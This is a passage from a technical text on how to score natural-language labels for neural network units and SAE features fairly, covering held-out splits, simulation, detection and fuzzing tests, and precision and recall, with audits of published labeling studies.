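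Next, the researcher freezes the label by saving its exact wording and a rule for deciding what fits it. For example, the rule might have to settle whether a report about a drought counts as bad weather. The researcher has to decide this beforehand, because it is tempting to say yes after learning that the unit activated on the report.

The researchers open the testing half only after they have written the label. They collect every sentence in it that activates the unit at least as strongly as the weakest of the ten used to write the label, which should give about ten more. They mix these with sentences that left the unit inactive, hide the activations, and ask someone to mark which sentences fit the label. A judge who knows that every sentence activated the unit will look for reasons to say that the label fits.

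Ten sentences is a small test. A perfect score on 100 randomly drawn sentences would raise the lower bound on recall from the 69% calculated earlier to 96%.

Splitting early also prevents the less obvious mistake of using the test examples to choose the unit. A researcher would make this mistake by reading the top examples of 50 units across the whole year, picking the unit whose examples look most alike, and splitting the data afterward. Kriegeskorte and colleagues made the same mistake on purpose when they chose voxels using all the scans and split the scans later.

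### How information leaks across the split

Near-duplicates are the simplest leak. A newspaper may print the same agency report about a gale on Monday and Tuesday. If one copy goes into the writing half and the other into the testing half, the label will fit the second copy because it fitted the first, so that part of the test is circular. Excerpts from one document cause a milder version of this problem because they share a subject and style. Splitting the examples by week rather than by sentence keeps most reports of one storm in the same half.

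Software can also leak examples from the writing set into the test set. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released for labeling SAE features. Delphi resets its random number generator to the same point before drawing the examples for writing a label and again before drawing those for testing it. As a result, the labeling model had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test examples for each feature. If a label fits all 10 of those but only half of the other 40, it scores 60% when it should score 50%.

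The most tempting leak is revising a label after seeing its score. Suppose a researcher tries ten worthless labels, each right half the time, on the same 20 held-out examples. The best of the ten will be right about 67% of the time on average, because the researcher has again used the same examples to choose the label and to score it.

Revision is still worth doing. OpenAI raised the scores of its automatic labels by having GPT-4, a large language model, suggest counterexamples and then revise the labels in light of the neurons' activations. But revising labels this way requires three sets of examples: one for writing the label, one for choosing among versions, and one for scoring the final version once.

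This matters more now that software agents do the revising. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the instructions for one such agent, which labels a feature by running a nine-step pipeline, changing something and running it again. The agent must record every pass as a numbered round, so a reader can at least count the attempts before the final label.

### Simulation: predicting activations from the label

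*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes the best-known early system for scoring machine-written labels on new text. The system labeled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read five top-activating excerpts, with the activation listed beside each token, and wrote a short label.

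Next came simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced. GPT-4, now acting as the simulator, received the label and ten new excerpts without their activations, and predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The correlation covers all the tokens in the ten excerpts together:

r = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √( Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² )

Here *a* is the real activation of a token, *p* is the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron score about 0. Multiplying all the predictions by ten wouldn't change the score, so the simulator has to predict where the neuron's activation is high and low, but not its scale.

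GPT-4 had not seen the scoring excerpts when it wrote the label, so the check was not strictly circular. But five of the ten scoring excerpts were also top activating excerpts, and the other five were random. Paulo and colleagues explain the mix as a way to save money. Most units are inactive on most text, so ten random excerpts might contain no activation, which would leave the correlation undefined. The drawback is that half the test comes from the same end of the activation range as the examples used to write the label, and a simulator can score well just by telling top excerpts from random ones.

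Most labels still scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a label scoring at least 0.8. Chen found an average score of 0.16 in a random sample of 400 of the neurons. These results count in the method's favor, because a circular check almost never gives scores this low. But a low score doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or the simulator may be bad at turning a correct label into a number for every token.

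### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute. In July 2024 EleutherAI introduced two tests that take less, which Paulo and colleagues then developed further. Both tests replace the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions.

In detection, a language model called the scorer receives the label and a few short texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 texts that activate it and 20 random texts that don't, and showed them to the scorer five at a time in random order.

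Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. In EleutherAI's version, 50 texts had the correct tokens marked, and another 20 had the same number of tokens marked at random from those that did not activate the feature.

Both tests usually use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct items that the scorer accepts and the share of incorrect items that it rejects. A scorer that accepts every item gets 0.5, however many of the items are correct.

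The two tests catch different mistakes. EleutherAI's example is a feature that activates on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would score well in fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in every activating text. Detection could expose the mistake only if the inactive texts include some with "stop" in other contexts, and random texts rarely do.

Many pipelines switched mainly because of cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with the language model Llama 70b. Detection would cost $588 and fuzzing $676. Simulation would cost $3,600 with access to the model's internal probabilities and $18,700 without it. With detection or fuzzing, a researcher on a fixed budget can therefore score each label on many more examples.

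Paulo and colleagues also argue that yes-or-no questions suit SAE features better. These features are inactive on nearly all text, so a label that predicts when a feature is active already captures most of its behavior. Using less compute did not noticeably hurt the results. Across 81 labels, fuzzing scores correlated with human ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

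Other results are less favorable to fuzzing. EleutherAI found that its scorers did very poorly at spotting wrongly marked texts. Van der Ben and colleagues had a model reword each label without changing its meaning, then scored every version on the same texts. Lasting differences between features accounted for 82% and 93% of the variation in detection scores in the two language models, but only 24% and 27% of the variation in fuzzing scores. Researchers should therefore keep a label's exact wording fixed, because even a harmless rewording can change its fuzzing score.

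Chen found another problem in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of the smallest version of GPT-2. The site shows each activating text as a 17-token excerpt centered on the strongest activation, so the middle token is nearly always marked, while it is almost never marked in the inactive texts. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

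Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks and partly guess their positions in the inactive texts. But a second rule, which only counts the marks, doesn't depend on that guess and scored 0.969.

In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake, which suggests they weren't relying on that rule. But a score of 0.84 is still weak evidence that a scorer needed the label. A simple safeguard is to run the test again with labels swapped between features. Chen did this in a simulation test on excerpts cut at random positions, and the average correlation fell from 0.331 with the right labels to 0.013 with the wrong ones.

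### How recent pipelines split their examples

Paulo and colleagues write each label from 40 activating examples and, in their main comparisons, score it on 100 activating and 100 inactive examples. They draw the activating test examples evenly from ten levels of activation, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. Neuronpedia's stored tests use only 20 activating and five inactive examples per feature.

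Van der Ben and colleagues write labels from a feature's ten highest-activating sequences. They describe their scoring sequences as held out, but they also define the activating examples for the detection test as the top ten sequences. If these are the same ten, half of that test is circular.

Their paper ends with a checklist of what researchers should report, including the dataset, the number of examples and how they chose them. The checklist does not include whether any of the scoring examples were also used to write the label. Adding this would be useful, since readers can't detect an overlap from the score or the number of examples.

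### Using a different model as the scorer

In both Bills and colleagues' system and EleutherAI's, the same model usually wrote the labels and scored them. This can hide a bad label. Suppose a model labels a unit "bad weather" when it responds only to wind, and the model tends to associate that phrase with wind. Its predictions will be accurate and the label will score highly, but a person who reads the label will expect the unit to respond to fog and snow as well. The score then measures how well the model can use its own label, although labels are meant to inform others.

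Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their rewording test, where one model both reworded the labels and scored them. They warn that this may have made the scores look more stable than they are.

There is little direct evidence on how strongly a model favors labels it wrote itself. Paulo and colleagues had two models score the same labels, and the two sets of detection and fuzzing scores had similar distributions. In simulation, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave higher scores on average than Llama 70b, even though Llama was their standard model for writing labels. If Llama strongly preferred its own wording, the results would have been pushed the other way. Scoring with a second model takes little extra work and rules the problem out, provided that model is capable enough, since smaller scorers give lower scores even to good labels.

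### Testing labels on newly gathered images

A stricter test uses inputs collected from outside the original dataset. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, on a network that sorts images into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets.

Researchers ran 1,370 images through a neural network. For each neuron, they separated the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum from those that reached 20% or less. They then used concept induction, in which a program searched about two million concepts for a description that was true of one group and false of the other. That description became the neuron's label, and they typed it into Google Images to collect up to 200 new pictures.

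Every label had looked excellent on the original images. Its coverage, which is the share of images that it put in the right group, was above 0.96 for all 50 neurons that were active at all. On the new images, the share that activated the neuron ranged from 0% to 100%:

| Label | Coverage on original images | New images of the label that activated the neuron | Other new images that did |
|---|---|---|---|
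| Road | 0.984 | 100% | 74% |
| Central reservation | 0.986 | 96% | 85% |
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
| Casserole | 0.999 | 45% | 36% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16% | 39% |
| Paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0% | 1% |

Dalal and colleagues called a label confirmed if at least 80% of the new images of the labeled thing activated the neuron. Of the 50 labels, 20 passed. For 21 labels, fewer than half of the new images activated the neuron. For 11, images of the labeled thing activated the neuron less often than images of other things did.

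Coverage was a poor guide partly because a label can score high just by rarely applying. If ten images activate a neuron strongly and 990 don't, a label that fits none of the 1,000 images still has a coverage of 0.99. So some of these labels may never have fitted the neuron's top images.

The new test was also easier than the paper's description suggests. According to the paper, an image counted as activating only if it reached 80% of the neuron's maximum, a threshold of 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. But in a later test, 91% of the crosswalk images supposedly passed this threshold even though their average activation was only 4.17, which is impossible. A follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), lists several of the same percentages as the share of images with any activation above zero, which is almost certainly what the 2023 figures count too.

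A label could also fail because the new images were of a different kind. Most of the crosswalk pictures that left the neuron inactive were computer-generated, whereas the original images were photographs. The earlier *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) shows how serious this can be. It tested 29 neurons on new Google images, after duplicates were removed by hand. Eleven neurons activated on more than 90% of the images and ten on less than 1%.

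The researchers had chosen those 29 neurons because each was active on more than half of the original images. Even randomly chosen original images would therefore have activated each neuron more than half the time. If the researchers counted activation the same way both times, a bad label can't explain a drop from over 50% to under 1%. Either the Google images were very different from the originals or something went wrong in the experiment.

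Dalal and colleagues also handled the main study's third split well. They held out 20% of the Google images while deciding which labels to confirm, then tested the 20 confirmed labels on those images. All 20 stayed above 80%. For every label except "building", the neuron's activations were significantly higher on images of the label than on other images. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) follows the same procedure.

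New images also allow a fair comparison of labeling methods, since none of the methods has seen them. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) confirmed 19 distinct labels from concept induction, 14 from GPT-4 and five from CLIP-Dissect, a program that labels neurons using a model trained on captioned images.

For language models, researchers can test a label on new texts written by another model. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on an automatic test, but none of the new texts written to activate those features did. For three of the eight, the problem may have been the texts, because they began with the words meant to activate the feature.

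### What the split removes and what it leaves

A clean split makes it much less likely that a label scores well by chance. In the earlier example, a search through 1,000 unrelated labels had a 58% chance of finding one that fitted at least seven of the ten top sentences. If the researcher then tests that label, unchanged, on ten new sentences, the chance that it fits at least seven is less than one in 1,000.

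Testing a label on more held-out examples of the same kind won't show whether it is too broad, or whether it holds only at the strongest activations or in one dataset.

A poor label can pass a test on newly gathered images if the researcher looks only at images that match it. In Dalal and colleagues' study, 96% of the new images of a central reservation activated the neuron with that label, easily enough to confirm it, but 85% of the images of other things also activated the neuron.

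## Choosing a score that can expose a wrong label

In Dalal and colleagues' test, 96% of new images of a central reservation activated the neuron labeled "central reservation", but so did 85% of the other images. The first number alone would have made the label look excellent. Many of the scores researchers use also stay high when a label is too broad or too narrow, even if every test example is held out.

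### Recall, precision and how to combine them

Suppose a researcher has a million newspaper sentences and a unit that activates on 10,000 of them. The label "bad weather" fits 2,000 sentences, and 900 of those activate the unit. The 100 sentences that activate it most strongly all fit the label.

Recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label, is 900 out of 10,000, or 0.09, so the label misses 91% of what activates the unit. Precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, is 900 out of 2,000, or 0.45, so most sentences about bad weather leave the unit inactive. A researcher who read only the top 100 sentences would see neither problem.

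An unrelated label that fitted 2,000 sentences would have a precision of about 0.01 and a recall of about 0.002. "Bad weather" scores 45 times higher on both, so the unit has something to do with weather, but the label is a poor guide to when the unit activates.

Two common scores combine recall and precision. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers:

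F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.15

Intersection over union (IoU), which Mu and Andreas used on pixels, is the 900 sentences that both fit the label and activate the unit divided by the 11,100 that do at least one, or 0.08. F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank labels in the same order and reporting both adds little.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't work for units that are rarely active. The label "bad weather" correctly predicts whether the unit is active for 98.98% of the sentences, but a label that fitted no sentence would be right for 99%.

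Papers sometimes swap the names "recall" and "precision". Oikarinen and colleagues explain that the terms have the meanings above if you treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, but switch if you treat the unit as a detector for what the label describes. F1 and IoU are the same either way.

### What raters of top examples measure

When raters look at a unit's top examples and mark which ones fit the label, they measure only recall among the strongest activations. They never see an input that fits the label but leaves the unit inactive, so precision can't affect the result.

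Oikarinen and colleagues score four labels for their unit that activates only on pets, using six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same score as the correct label, "pet", because it doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. Precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, so only IoU ranks "pet" first.

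Recall remains popular mainly because it is cheap, since someone has to judge only the top inputs.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to find out which scores have these faults. Both start with a unit and a label that matches it well. The missing labels test removes half of the label's matches at random, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds random matches until the label fits twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

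They tried 18 scores on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases in every version of both tests. Here are some of the results for real units:

| Score | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
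| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC, ranking inputs by activation | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |

Of the 18 scores, only the last five in the table passed. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for judges who give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. It averages precision over the recall levels that different confidence cutoffs produce.

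Most of the other scores failed because they don't work well for units that rarely activate. Suppose a unit activates on 1,000 of a million inputs, and a wrong label fits those inputs plus 1,000 others. Compared with the correct label, precision drops from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, falls by just 0.0005, because the wrong label still fits every activating input and is wrong on only 1,000 of the 999,000 inactive ones.

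A detection test with 20 random inactive texts has the same problem, because there is a 98% chance that none of them would be among the 1,000 inputs that the broad label gets wrong.

When a real label is too broad, the extra inputs it covers aren't random, so the researchers also tried replacing image categories with the next category up in a standard hierarchy. The same five scores still did well. Some of the scores that had failed now dropped much more often, as they should when a label is too broad. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units instead of none, so the random test probably exaggerates how often these scores miss a real mistake.

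A score can pass both tests and still be bad. Cosine similarity passes, but adding 1 to every activation ruined its ability to pick out correct labels, even though a constant shift doesn't change what a unit responds to. In a separate comparison on units with known labels, correlation ranked correct labels above incorrect ones better than any other score did. Most of those units were in a model's final layer, where each unit stands for one category, so correlation may not be the best score for the messier units inside a network.

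A stable score can still have one of these faults. Detection was the most stable of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues compared, but they calculated it as an AUC on top-activating and random texts, so it is a poor test for overly broad labels.

### How top-and-random sampling hides broad labels

Correlation passes both tests only if the researcher samples inputs uniformly from the whole dataset. Bills and colleagues instead used top-and-random sampling, an equal mix of top-activating and random excerpts. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, an overly broad label lowered the correlation for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling.

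The problem gets worse when units are active less often. On simulated units, the score fell in 93% of trials when the unit was active on one in 10 inputs, in 23% when it was one in 100, and in 3% when it was one in 1,000. Many SAE features are active that rarely or less.

Chen measured how well a simulator can score just by telling the top excerpts from the random ones. On OpenAI's published data, Chen tried a rule that read neither the labels nor the text and predicted activity throughout the five top excerpts and none in the others. It scored 0.227, while GPT-4 averaged 0.160. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the order in which OpenAI's files list the excerpts, and Chen thought of it only after seeing the data. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score from a rule that ignores the label.

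Researchers can oversample active inputs without biasing the result if they weight each input by the number of inputs it represents. In the weather example, suppose a researcher draws 50 of the 10,000 active sentences and 50 of the 990,000 inactive ones. Each active sentence in the sample gets a weight of 200, and each inactive one gets a weight of 19,800.

This correction gives the right answer on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Only one inactive sentence in 900 is about bad weather, so about 95% of such samples would include none, and the researcher would estimate a precision of 1 when the true figure is 0.45. If the sample included one, the estimate would drop to about 0.04.

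In their study with paid online raters, Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this noise by changing how they sampled images. They used an image model called SigLIP to guess which images fitted each label. They combined these guesses with the unit's activations to find images likely to affect the correlation, sampled those images more often, and corrected for the uneven sampling afterward. This took about one-thirtieth as many ratings as even sampling for the same accuracy.

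Another difficulty was that raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a label fits 2,000 of a million inputs, that error rate produces about 130,000 false matches and only 1,740 true ones. The researchers allowed for these errors by using Bayes' rule to combine each image's ratings with SigLIP's prediction. Together, the two methods cut the cost of scoring 1,000 labels from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

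The labels did badly, with average correlations between 0.12 and 0.19 for the five labeling methods. Rating errors probably account for some of this, and a label that names one thing can't do well on a neuron that responds to several. The winning method also used SigLIP to write its labels, which might have given it an advantage, but it still won when the researchers left out SigLIP's guesses when combining the ratings.

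### An audit of OpenAI's best-scoring labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether labels with high simulation scores are accurate. They found roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's data whose labels scored at least 0.8, randomly sampled 300 of them, and measured each label's precision and recall.

For precision, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one in a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron activated on those words. For recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fitted the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

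Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the original labels did carry information about their neurons. But on average, about a third of the words that fit a label didn't activate its neuron, and half of the words that activated the neuron didn't fit the label.

One neuron, labeled "days of the week", activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labeled "color-related words", activated in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but not on "magenta". These mistakes are easy to miss when reading top examples, because a reader can't tell from the list whether "Thursday" is missing by chance or because the neuron doesn't activate on it.

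The recall figure is somewhat harsh because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's scores were meant to show how well a label explains a neuron's strongest activations. The same choice makes the precision figure more damaging, since even a faint activation would have counted in the label's favor.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so among these labels, a higher simulation score did not mean a better label. A researcher therefore can't safely pick the most trustworthy labels by taking the highest-scoring ones from OpenAI's list. The scores could still be useful in general, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a good score might not predict much within such a narrow range.

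An invented example from the paper shows how a bad label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If the test sentences cover both years equally, precision is 0.5. The five top excerpts in OpenAI's test would all contain "2000", so the mistake could lower the score only if "2001" appeared in one of the five random ones. If a share *p* of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability of that is:

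1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5*p*

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time. Drawing all ten excerpts at random wouldn't help much, because "2001" would still be rare. The precision test catches the mistake because it uses text chosen to activate the neuron if the label is right.

### Harder examples that should not activate the unit

Inactive examples that resemble the active ones can also expose a label that is too broad. For each SAE feature it tests, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 50 random inactive examples and up to 50 more in which that feature is inactive but a similar one is active. If a feature that responds to gales is labeled "bad weather", an example that activates a fog feature is much more likely to reveal the mistake than a random sentence about house prices.

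McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a score based on the same idea. For each feature, the tester finds others that tend to activate on the same texts. The tester then pairs a text that activates only the feature being tested with a text that activates only one of those others. A language model picks the text that better fits the label. If the label is equally true of both features, the model should pick correctly about half the time.

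McCann hasn't tried the score on real features, but a set of 722 hand-labeled features shows the need for something like it. The features shared just 235 labels, and 101 of the features were labeled "plural nouns". Some of the annotators' notes mentioned more specific details, such as scientific contexts or algebra, that weren't in the labels.

Several features can correctly share a label. The 101 features came from two models and many layers, and several may well respond to plural nouns in general. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would penalize an accurate label as much as a vague one, so the pairwise test is better.

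### When similar texts don't activate the feature

Precision is sometimes low because the unit itself is unreliable, even when the label is right. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests for this without using labels. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated an SAE feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. Statisticians often use "sensitivity" to mean recall, but here it is closer to precision, because it estimates the precision of a label that describes the examples perfectly and adds nothing else.

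Most features did well. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. But in one of the larger SAEs, 82 of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

The study probably understates the problem, because it left out features that were too rare or that stopped activating on their own examples once the researchers shortened them. These exclusions removed 79% of features in the largest SAEs.

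Poor imitations by the language model can explain only some of the failures. People compared 62 of the failed texts with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of other texts that did activate the feature.

If people can't tell the failed texts from the real examples, they can't write a label that separates them. One known cause is feature absorption. SAE training rewards few active features, so a general "math" feature may stay inactive on text about algebra if an "algebra" feature is active. The accurate label would be "math, except algebra", but nobody would guess the exception from the top examples.

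*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures sensitivity by rewriting texts without changing their meaning, but warns that some rare features rightly respond to details of vocabulary or grammar that a rewrite changes. For example, a feature for the word "gale" should stay inactive when a text says "strong wind". A low score is therefore a reason to recheck the label, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the label or the feature.

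*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* also reports that, in early trials, adding a feature's automatic label to the prompt made the language model's new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, the researchers thought the labels were sometimes too general and had led the model away from what the examples had in common.

### Why generated inputs favor narrow labels

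Generated inputs make it easy to test a label when a dataset contains few matching examples. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels for vision units this way. An image generator makes pictures from the label, and the researchers run these and a set of ordinary photographs through the network and compare the unit's activations on the two sets. One of their scores is the AUC, which Bykov and colleagues also used.

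The test of the method used units in a network's final layer, where the correct label is known. In one network, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98, while random labels averaged 0.47, close to chance. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same things.

This check shows that the method can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, which is much easier than distinguishing it from a slightly wrong one. Generated pictures of dogs would activate the unit that responds to pets just as well as pictures of assorted pets would, and both sets would be compared with the same photographs, so "dog" and "pet" would get about the same score. If the unit responded a little more to dogs than to cats, the wrong label, "dog", would score higher.

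The test is biased toward narrow labels because it counts only the generated pictures as matches. Some of the ordinary photographs also fit the label, but nobody has marked them, so the test can't measure how much of the unit's activity the label misses. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this limits researchers to scores that fail the missing labels test, including the AUC that Kopf and colleagues use.

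The best remedy is to use generated inputs only to measure precision, and to measure recall on real data, as Huang and colleagues did. Another remedy is to have a model judge whether the label fits each input, including the ordinary photographs. *FADE* (2025) scores SAE features and their labels in four ways, and finds that methods that use a single score often give incomplete or misleading labels.

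Generated inputs can also fail to expose a label that is too broad if they include only typical cases. If an image generator asked for "bad weather" produces only storms, that label will pass for a unit that responds only to storms. It is safer to list different cases first, such as fog, snow, hail and drought, and generate examples of each.

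## Testing the label at lower activations

Held-out top examples test a label only at high activations. Suppose the newspaper unit's activations run from 0 to 10, and the ten strongest sentences in both the writing half and the testing half are all above 8. If both sets are about storms, the researcher has good evidence that the label fits activations above 8, but none about the thousands of sentences where the unit is active at 3 or 5. Reading more top examples barely helps, because the unit in the earlier example was active on 10,000 sentences, and the top 100 are only 1% of them.

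### Dividing the range into bands

To test the rest of the range, a researcher can divide it into five bands of equal width and draw the same number of sentences at random from each. A judge then marks which sentences fit the label, as in the held-out test. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 100 sentences per band, there is at least a 95% probability that the measured shares of fitting sentences in all five bands are within about 0.16 of the true shares.

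For the weather unit, the true shares might look like this:

| Activation | Active sentences | Share that fit "bad weather" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 400 | 75% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 2 to 4 | 2,500 | 4% |
| 0 to 2 | 6,000 | 1.7% |

The label describes the strongest activations very well but is nearly useless for activations below 4. It still has some relevance there, because even in the lowest band, sentences about bad weather are eight times as common as they are among all sentences, where they make up only 0.2%.

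To get one number for the whole range, the researcher has to decide how much each band counts:

R = Σ *N*<sub>b</sub>*e*<sub>b</sub>*r*<sub>b</sub> / Σ *N*<sub>b</sub>*e*<sub>b</sub>

Here *r*<sub>b</sub> is the share of sentences in band *b* that fit the label, *N*<sub>b</sub> is the number of active sentences in the band, and *e*<sub>b</sub> is the weight of each one. If every sentence has a weight of 1, R is ordinary recall, which is 0.09. If the weight is the activation at the middle of the band, R rises to 0.22. A third choice is to set the unit's activation to zero on each sentence and use the change in the network's output as the weight.

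Averaging the five percentages gives 0.42, which mostly reflects where the researcher set the band boundaries. It is safer to publish the whole table, including the counts. Bands with equal numbers of sentences have a different drawback. With ten such bands, the top one would hold 1,000 sentences and mix the 100 strongest with 900 others.

### How much the top images matter in a vision network

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effect of different activation levels in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The units they studied were channels, each of which responds to the same pattern at every position in an image. They averaged each channel's activations over all positions to get one number per image.

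They ablated one channel at a time, which means they replaced its activations with zero, and ran 50,000 photographs through the network. For each photograph they recorded the change in accuracy and in loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. They expressed both changes as fractions of the network's totals and combined them into one effect. Then they ranked the photographs by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of the effects, ignoring whether each was good or bad for the network. These are the averages over all channels:

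| Photographs, ranked by activation | Share of the channel's total effect | Effect per photograph, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 77% | 1.5 times |

Each top photograph contributes far more to the effect than a typical one, but there are too few of them to account for much of it. MILAN, a program that labels a channel from its top 15 images, therefore relies on images that account for about 0.25% of the effect. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, with the top tenth of photographs accounting for 12% of it in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

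These figures may exaggerate how much there is to explain at lower activations. The study ignores the direction of each effect, so small random changes add up instead of canceling. A channel could therefore have a large total effect on photographs where its activation has no particular meaning.

The percentages also don't apply to SAE features. A channel's average over a whole photograph is rarely exactly zero, so ablating the channel changes something on almost every photograph. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, and ablating it on those tokens changes nothing.

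### Labels with weights

Channel 136 of a ResNet-50 model responds most strongly to pictures of snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. A reader who sees only the top examples would miss the animals, and testing the label "snow" on held-out top images would still confirm it. Channel 140 responds to birds across its activation range, although the kind of bird changes with the activation.

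Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to write a label as a weighted sum of concepts. The label for channel 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the activation for a new image, *x*, they multiply each weight by the probability that the image contains the concept:

*s*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>P(*c*<sub>1</sub> | *x*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>P(*c*<sub>2</sub> | *x*) + …

The larger a concept's weight, the stronger the activation it predicts, so one label covers several activation levels. The program fits the weights on 70% of the images, adding up to ten concepts one at a time, as long as each improves the predictions enough.

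On held-out images, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. Labels from CLIP-Dissect, which uses the top 100 images, reached 0.19, and MILAN's reached 0.09. The new method and the scorer both used versions of SigLIP, which might have raised the method's score, but a variant that relied on the dataset's own category labels still reached 0.29. The new labels drew on the whole range of activations and could also name more concepts than the old ones, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

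A stricter test replaced the channel's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A perfect label would score 1, and always predicting the channel's average would score 0. The weighted labels scored 0.07, more than three times as much as any earlier method. Covering the whole range of activations helps, but the labels still leave most of what these channels do unexplained.

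### A separate label for each band

Another approach is to write a separate label for each part of the activation range. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five bands by clustering, then searched for the best label in each band using Mu and Andreas's method with up to three concepts per label. One neuron responded to streets, and the settings became more specific as its activation rose. Another had labels involving windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

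Their results also show that a high score can be misleading at low activations. The labels for the lowest band had an average IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the top band, but many were uninformative, such as "black or blue or grey". Colors like these and weak activations both appear in nearly every image, so they overlap a lot whatever the neuron does.

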